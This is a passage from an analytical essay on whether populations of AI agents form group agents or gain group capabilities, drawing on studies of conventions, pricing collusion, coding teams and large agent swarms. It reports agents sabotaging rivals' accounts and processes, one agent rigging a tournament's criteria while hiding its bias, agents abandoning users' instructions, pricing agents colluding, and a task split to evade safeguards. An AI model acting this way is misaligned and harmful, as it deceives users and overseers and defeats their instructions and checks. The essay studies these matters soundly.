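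Adding a new option would also show that nobody is trying to lower P. Suppose any agent can spend 3 minutes on maintenance that makes A one minute faster for everyone. With all ten at A, this would lower P from 55 to 45, so an agent that wanted a low P would do it. None of the ten will, because each would spend 3 minutes to save itself 1. Like the companies in the production web, the agents reliably reach the same outcome without looking for better ways to reach it.

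### Groups without a consistent aim

Many populations don't have even the appearance of a single aim. Suppose three purchasing agents from different firms vote on a day for joint deliveries:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
| Agent 2 | Wednesday | Friday | Monday |
| Agent 3 | Friday | Monday | Wednesday |

Monday beats Wednesday by 2 to 1, Wednesday beats Friday by 2 to 1, and Friday beats Monday by 2 to 1. Each agent's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so it is hard to say what the group wants. If the group voted between two days and then between the winner and the third, the third day would always win, so whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. If every change of day cost a small fee, a majority would vote to pay it each time, and after three changes the group would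 be back where it started, minus three fees.

Markets can behave as inconsistently as groups that vote. Economists often model all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" individual who makes the best choices for itself. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is usually a mistake. Even if every consumer chooses sensibly, consumers as a whole may buy one bundle of goods when they could have afforded a second, and later buy the second when they could have afforded the first, which a textbook consumer would never do.

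A single-agent model may also fit total purchases perfectly and still be misleading. If a new rule affects only some traders, a representative that matched the market before the rule may not match it afterwards. Kirman describes an example by Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another although every consumer has the opposite preference. An economist who used the representative to choose between the two would make everyone worse off. This can happen because the representative only has to match what people buy in total, which doesn't determine how well off each of them is.

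Jackson and Yariv find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative who inherits the structure of people's preferences exists only under strict conditions. For example, each person's utility must be linear in what they receive, so that a second meal is worth as much as the first. AI agents told to maximise profit might come closer to meeting this condition than people do, since each extra dollar counts the same for them. Even then, agents that each maximise their own profit need not maximise the total.

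None of these results is about AI, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The proof about P assumes that agents move one at a time and only when they gain from moving. Copies of one model may all move at once. If service B took 6 minutes and all ten agents were using it, each would see that service A was empty and switch. All ten would then wait 10 minutes, switch back, and perhaps repeat this indefinitely.

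Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a real case in which agents overloaded a shared system. They had to submit jobs through it, but its capacity was limited and they had no other way to coordinate. They used programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. None of the agents had this outcome as a goal, and calling it the group's goal would not help to explain it.

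### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models would settle on a common convention without anyone asking them to. In each round, the experimenters paired two of 24 agents at random, and each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Agents remembered their last five encounters, but the experimenters didn't tell them that they belonged to a population.

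With all four models tested, the whole population eventually used the same letter. With three of the models, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Some letters became the shared choice much more often than others, even with models that initially showed no preference among the ten.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In its second encounter, it almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed, so M still had no advantage. The bias appeared in the third encounter. After two failed attempts, one playing Q and then M and the other M and then Q, the agents did not behave as mirror images of each other:

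| First attempt | Second attempt | Probability of choosing the first letter it had played |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% for M |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% for Q |

Agents therefore chose M slightly more often, their partners learned from this, and the advantage grew until everyone used M.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. That is true if we test individuals only with an empty memory. But an individual agent also reacts differently to matching histories, and a tester could find this by giving a single agent invented memories. This small asymmetry matters in a group because each agent's choice becomes part of another agent's history. An individualist can explain the result, but only by testing agents in situations that other agents would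 create.

The experimenters then added agents that always used the other letter. In one model's population, these agents overturned the weaker convention when they made up just 2% of the population. In another model's population, they had to make up 67% to overturn the stronger convention. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

These populations can move to the stronger letter without having it as a goal, just as a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push. If the experimenters banned M, the agents would probably settle on Q, since each only tries to match its partner. A population that had M as its goal would have to get around the ban, for example by adopting a different symbol to stand for M, and nothing in the experiment suggests that these populations would.

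Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a more natural setting for such conventions because its agents have different owners, but behavior there is also harder to interpret. If many agents repeat a slogan, they may have picked it up from one another, but their owners may also have asked them to post it, or they may run on similar models that tend to write the same thing. Removing the slogan from some agents' feeds would help show how much it spreads through contact. Even if it did spread this way, it might only be a fashion. We would have better evidence of a collective aim if moderators filtered out the slogan and agents who had never discussed it with their owners began dividing up the work of getting it past the filter.

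### Measuring more than the sum of the parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for coordination using data alone, without considering the agents' goals. The ten agents in the experiment share a goal, but the same measures could be applied to agents with opposed aims, such as those in a market.

Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The task is harder when the agents all react alike, because if all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the sum drops by 50 and may overshoot the target. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent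 also got a persona. In the third, agents got personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

The measures rely on synergy, which is information that several sources carry only jointly. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights up if the results differ. Knowing one result doesn't help anyone predict the lamp, whereas knowing both is enough. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do separately:

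S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here V_t is the group's error in round *t*, X_{k,t} is agent *k*'s guess, and I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. A positive S means the group's current error reduces our uncertainty about its next error by more than the sum of the reductions from each guess separately. The test can miss synergy because the formula subtracts the same information ten times if ten agents carry it.

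Pooling all the groups gave strong evidence of synergy in every condition, but only about 3.5% of single groups passed the test at the 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance. A separate measure of how well any three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error was close to zero, except in groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents. In those groups, three agents' guesses predicted little more than the best pair's did, so the agents seem to have aligned themselves with the same feedback rather than formed complicated alliances.

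Thinking about others did not significantly raise the overall success rate. Groups did better when their members both followed the same signal and made different contributions, but neither predicted success by itself. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. A thousand copies that all do the same thing would therefore fail this test, even if they did great damage together.

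Synergy doesn't make a group an agent either, since the lamp and the two coins also have it, and Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from it. The measures show how parts depend on one another in observed behaviour, but not what they would do if something changed. An experimenter could test this by freezing three agents' guesses halfway through a game. The others would probably make up the difference, because they would still get feedback that the sum was wrong. To find out whether the group could do more, the experimenter would have to make the target unreachable by ordinary guessing but leave another legitimate way to reach it.

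### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms learning to charge more than the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Calvano and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this can happen with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. According to Pierucci and colleagues, such programs can reach high prices without communicating, though the result depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

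A simple example shows why high prices can last. Suppose two sellers buy a product for $10 and split 100 customers when their prices are equal. At $14, each earns $200 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $13 gets all the customers and earns $300 that round, but if its rival charges $11 from then on and the seller matches it, each earns only $50 a round. The price cut leaves the seller no better off if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. With eight sellers, that figure rises to about 87%, because each starts with fewer customers but could still get all 100 by cutting its price.

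This helps explain why both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more firms, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes. It also fits the finding of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that differences in patience among sellers undermine collusion, since the least patient seller has the most to gain from an early price cut. Markets with many different AI agents may therefore be less prone to collusion than experiments with copies of one model suggest.

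Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They then shared an intention, so they no longer lacked a common goal. But when the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the cent through a public list.

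This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to blocking a population's route and finding that it takes another. It is still weak evidence of a collective agent, because Anthropic doesn't report closing the channel on a group that had already used it, and any seller can match a public price because it expects to profit. Researchers could let a group collude through the private channel, close the channel midway, and then hide the public prices too. They could also add an obstacle that no single seller would find worth removing, as in the test for the production web. If the sellers found a way to share the cost of removing it without being able to bargain openly, their behavior would be harder to explain by modeling them as separate profit-seekers.

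Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two firms, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. An engineer who tested one firm's software against a competitor without it might therefore have seen no problem.

Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly reported an intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning was a poor guide to how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still charged more than the competitive level in both markets. A regulator who looked only for a hidden plan could miss a high price that each seller explains honestly.

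### Three agents rewriting the same code

In one experiment, Anthropic told each of three copies of a Claude model to convert the same program into a different language, so they couldn't all succeed. The copies worked from separate machines, with the program on a fourth, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own programs as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the endings into force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), and truce (every agent accepted a settlement). Most trials with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, although in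 some of these an agent first locked out its rivals before letting them back in.

Each agent behaved like an agent in the full sense, because it looked for a new method when a rival blocked the old one, but the three together did not behave like a single agent. Together they kept the program from working properly in any language, an outcome none of them wanted. If an administrator had banned one kind of sabotage, the fight would probably have continued by other means, but only because each agent was resourceful.

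The truces are more interesting for group agency. Agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After it won, the other two handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

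Three agents with incompatible goals made a rule for reaching a decision, and two of them accepted a result that went against their users' instructions. On List and Pettit's account, this is a step towards a group agent, even though the agents started with no common goal. It is also a warning about alignment, because they did so under a rule that no user had approved and that the winner had tried to bias in its own favour.

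But a single decision doesn't make a lasting agent. To test whether the arrangement was more than a one-off bargain, researchers could replace one of the losers with a new copy that had the original instructions and access to the record of the tournament. If the newcomer reopened the dispute, the rule would have bound only the agents that made it. If it accepted the result, or the other two held it to the result without excluding it, the three would have something closer to a constitution. Researchers could also give them a new dispute, perhaps over which database to use, and see whether they settled it by the same rule and kept the second decision consistent with the first.

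## Capabilities that no member has

A group's capabilities depend on more than its members' skills. Each of the three agents that fought over one program could have converted it alone, but they interfered with each other's work.

A group can do something in a thin sense if some combination of its members' actions would succeed. In a thick sense, the members must also be able to find such a combination and carry it out.

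Suppose a safe opens with a six-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong attempts. One AI agent knows the first three digits, another knows the last three, and neither knows that the other exists. If the first agent sent its digits to the second, the second could type all six, so the pair can open the safe in the thin sense. But neither has a reason to send its digits to anyone. Alone, each agent has a 0.3% chance of guessing its missing digits within three attempts.

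Besides knowing about each other, the agents need a way to communicate, and each has to trust that the other's digits are right. They also have to settle who types the code, or each may wait for the other's message. Once these conditions are met, they can open the safe in the thick sense, although neither has gained a new skill.

Coalition logic, a formal theory of what groups can achieve, uses the thin sense. In its basic form, a group can bring about a result if its members have a combination of actions that guarantees it, whatever everyone else does. This condition is very weak because nobody has to know which actions those are. Even an agent that knows none of the digits can open the safe in this sense, because it could type the right six. A capability has to be reliable, so the idea of capability is much closer to the thick sense.

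Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, analyses what groups do rather than what they can do, but the analysis also explains how the pair could succeed. Write E_*i* φ for "*i* brings about φ" and A_*j* φ for "*j* tries to bring about φ". Then *i* successfully assists *j* if

E_*i*(A_*j* φ → φ) ∧ A_*j* φ.

In words, *i* makes sure that *j* will succeed if it tries, and *j* does try. If φ means that the safe is open, *i* assists by supplying its digits of the code, and *j* tries by typing the code. It follows that the pair opened the safe, but not that either agent did. Individualists can accept this, because Troquard defines what a group does by who helps whom within it, without adding a further agent.

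The gap between the two senses can be large. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had information of its own that should have been decisive for the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, however, at least three of the four agents voted for the better option in only 17% to 36% of trials. Random voting would have produced that result 31% of the time. Only groups running Mythos 5 did well, at about 85%. Human groups often fail in the same way, because people discuss what everyone already knows and don't press the facts that only they have.

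### Superintelligence in many parts

Several writers have argued that a system of many parts could be extremely capable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind. Drexler's AI services would together cover a very wide range of tasks without a unified agent in charge. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of limited agents with complementary skills.

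The number of agents is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, then for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people on Earth. But if they pooled what they knew as badly as most of Anthropic's groups of four did, many of their abilities as a group would remain weak.

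Groups can have an advantage over single agents because they use more compute, they divide up the work, or their members learn things from one another that none would have found out alone. More compute alone can let a population reliably do something that no member can reliably do in one attempt. If an agent solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent agents will solve it. But each solution is the work of one agent, which could have made all 50 attempts itself given enough time. To test whether working together adds anything, researchers have to compare a group with independent agents that use the same amount of compute.

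### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. It compared this group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

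Most of this difference arose because the group used more tokens and searched more directories, not because its members cooperated. The group used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64. Roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. That leaves about 32 for the group and 21 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per find when only the core directories are counted.

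The group may still have been better at deciding where to look, since its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search. But it missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, so it was not simply a stronger version of them. A better test would give 45 agents the same instructions, number of tokens and freedom to search anywhere as the group, but no forum.

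### Teams of ten

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did match the compute. They used 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Most of their agents ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours each. Ten agents either worked independently or shared a forum, and in both cases only the best submission counted.

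On 8 of the 12 tasks, a team of ten did better on average than the best of ten independent agents. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten scored 69.1 and a team scored 79.0.

The most likely explanation for this difference is that agents could start from results they would not have had alone. They mostly told each other what they had tried and how well it scored, with tags such as WIN and FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. On another task, most agents began announcing their experiments in advance after one of them did, which may have prevented some duplicate work. Compute can't explain the difference, and a planned division of labour probably can't either, because the agents had no roles and nobody assigned them work.

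The best evidence of a group capability comes from Carleson Formalization, a task in which agents have to write a difficult proof for a computer to check. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100. An average team of ten scored 23.2, using a tenth of the compute that the 100 agents used together, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. But this depended on the model, since a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol outscored a Qwen team on the same task.

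Larger teams sometimes did worse. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is μ + *a_N*σ. The factor *a_N* is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. In the network task, σ was 11.8 for single agents and 8.5 for teams of ten, which gives:

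- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

Ten teams have fewer chances of a lucky result, but their higher average outweighs this. A single team of 100 has only one chance, so it needs a much higher average to win, which it may not have because agents that copy each other tend to settle on the same solution. However, Wang and colleagues ran at most five teams of any size above ten. Agents in the largest teams also saw only the newest and unread posts in the forum's index, so a better forum might have helped them.

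### When dividing the work helps

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a lead agent delegates work to others. The agents had to recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. Teams did better than lone agents but cost three to seven times as much, so we can't tell whether a lone agent with the same budget would have caught up.

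The experiments show which work was worth delegating. In some teams, the workers only explored the program and planned, while the lead wrote and tested all the code. These teams scored as well as teams that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the results as teams grew, but adding programmers beyond four didn't help, because the lead then had more files to fit together. A cheaper model was good enough for planning but made the results worse when it wrote code.

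The workers were therefore most useful when each found out something different about the program and reported it to the lead. The benefit of dividing the work is hard to separate here from the benefit of pooling information. On other tasks, where the agents already had an outline of the program and so had less to discover, delegating the coding helped most.

Dividing agents into fixed roles doesn't always help. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team that includes a planner and an executor with a single agent. With equal compute, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, well within the noise. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team tied with the single agent at 73.9%.

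When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work and collected reports, teams did worse than independent agents on three tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. These results fit the idea that the forum teams did well because their members could share information freely.

Copies of one model have the same skills, so dividing work among them mainly saves time and keeps each agent from having to remember too much. Dividing work should matter more when the members have different tools, data or permissions. For example, an agent that has only half the digits of a code can't work out the rest by thinking for longer. A patchwork AGI would depend on these differences, but none of these experiments tests them.

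### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations that describe fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found a proof after 88 hours. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

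OpenAI reports no attempt by a lone agent or a smaller group to solve the same problem with the same compute. The closest comparison is a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. During the project, researchers also gave different groups different versions of the problem, supplied the agents with the solution to the related problem, and used an AI tool to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on. We don't know whether the agents would have found the proof without this outside help.

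A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked version of the proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Hansen thinks the computer-checked version probably solves the problem.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, has said he has no evidence that 10,000 agents were needed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that he would give the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the new model most of it. On this view, a single agent might have found the proof eventually, but at 100 tokens a second it would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens.

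Other evidence also suggests that large groups mostly save time. In tests of Claude Opus 5.5, groups of 100 agents did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that a swarm of *N* agents running GPT-5.6 Sol works *N*^λ times as fast as one agent, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many agents would then be only three to five times as fast.

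It is less clear whether groups can do things that a lone agent could not do even with unlimited time. *Understanding AI* describes a study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat individuals that had plenty of time. It also describes one task that only a team completed. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also achieved things that lone agents probably could not. In a cyberattack, however, speed alone may give a group a capability that its members lack, because defenders will eventually fix the weakness the attackers are trying to exploit.

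### Ability with nobody in charge

A market can have a very wide range of abilities in the thin sense. Suppose a million AI agents with different owners have, between them, all the skills, tools and permissions needed to shut down a country's power grid. Some combination of their actions would cause a shutdown, but perhaps no agent is looking for that combination or knows that it exists. In Troquard's logic, a group tries to bring something about only if every member tries to, which Troquard admits is probably too simple. A market would almost never meet this condition.

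Markets turn some thin abilities into reliable results without anyone directing them. Bakers respond to prices and customers, so a city gets its bread even though nobody is responsible for feeding it. The production web's ability to supply itself without people would arise in a similar way. But this process works only where each step benefits whoever takes it, which is why the countries in the pollution model can't rely on it.

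Capability and agency therefore don't always occur together. A market can reliably produce things that no trader could make alone, without having any goal of its own. A group can also have a decision procedure and still do badly. Anthropic's groups of four had a vote and all the facts they needed, but most chose worse than a single agent with the same facts.

The market's thin abilities become dangerous if someone can use them. A buyer with enough money could hire a different agent for each part of a plan, much as the hackers who used Claude split their campaign into harmless-looking subtasks. The buyer, which could itself be an AI system, would then be an agent using the market as its tool, even though none of the sellers had changed. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do, and the same is probably true of markets. Evaluators could give a test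 buyer a fixed budget and see what it can assemble from agents that have each passed safety tests.
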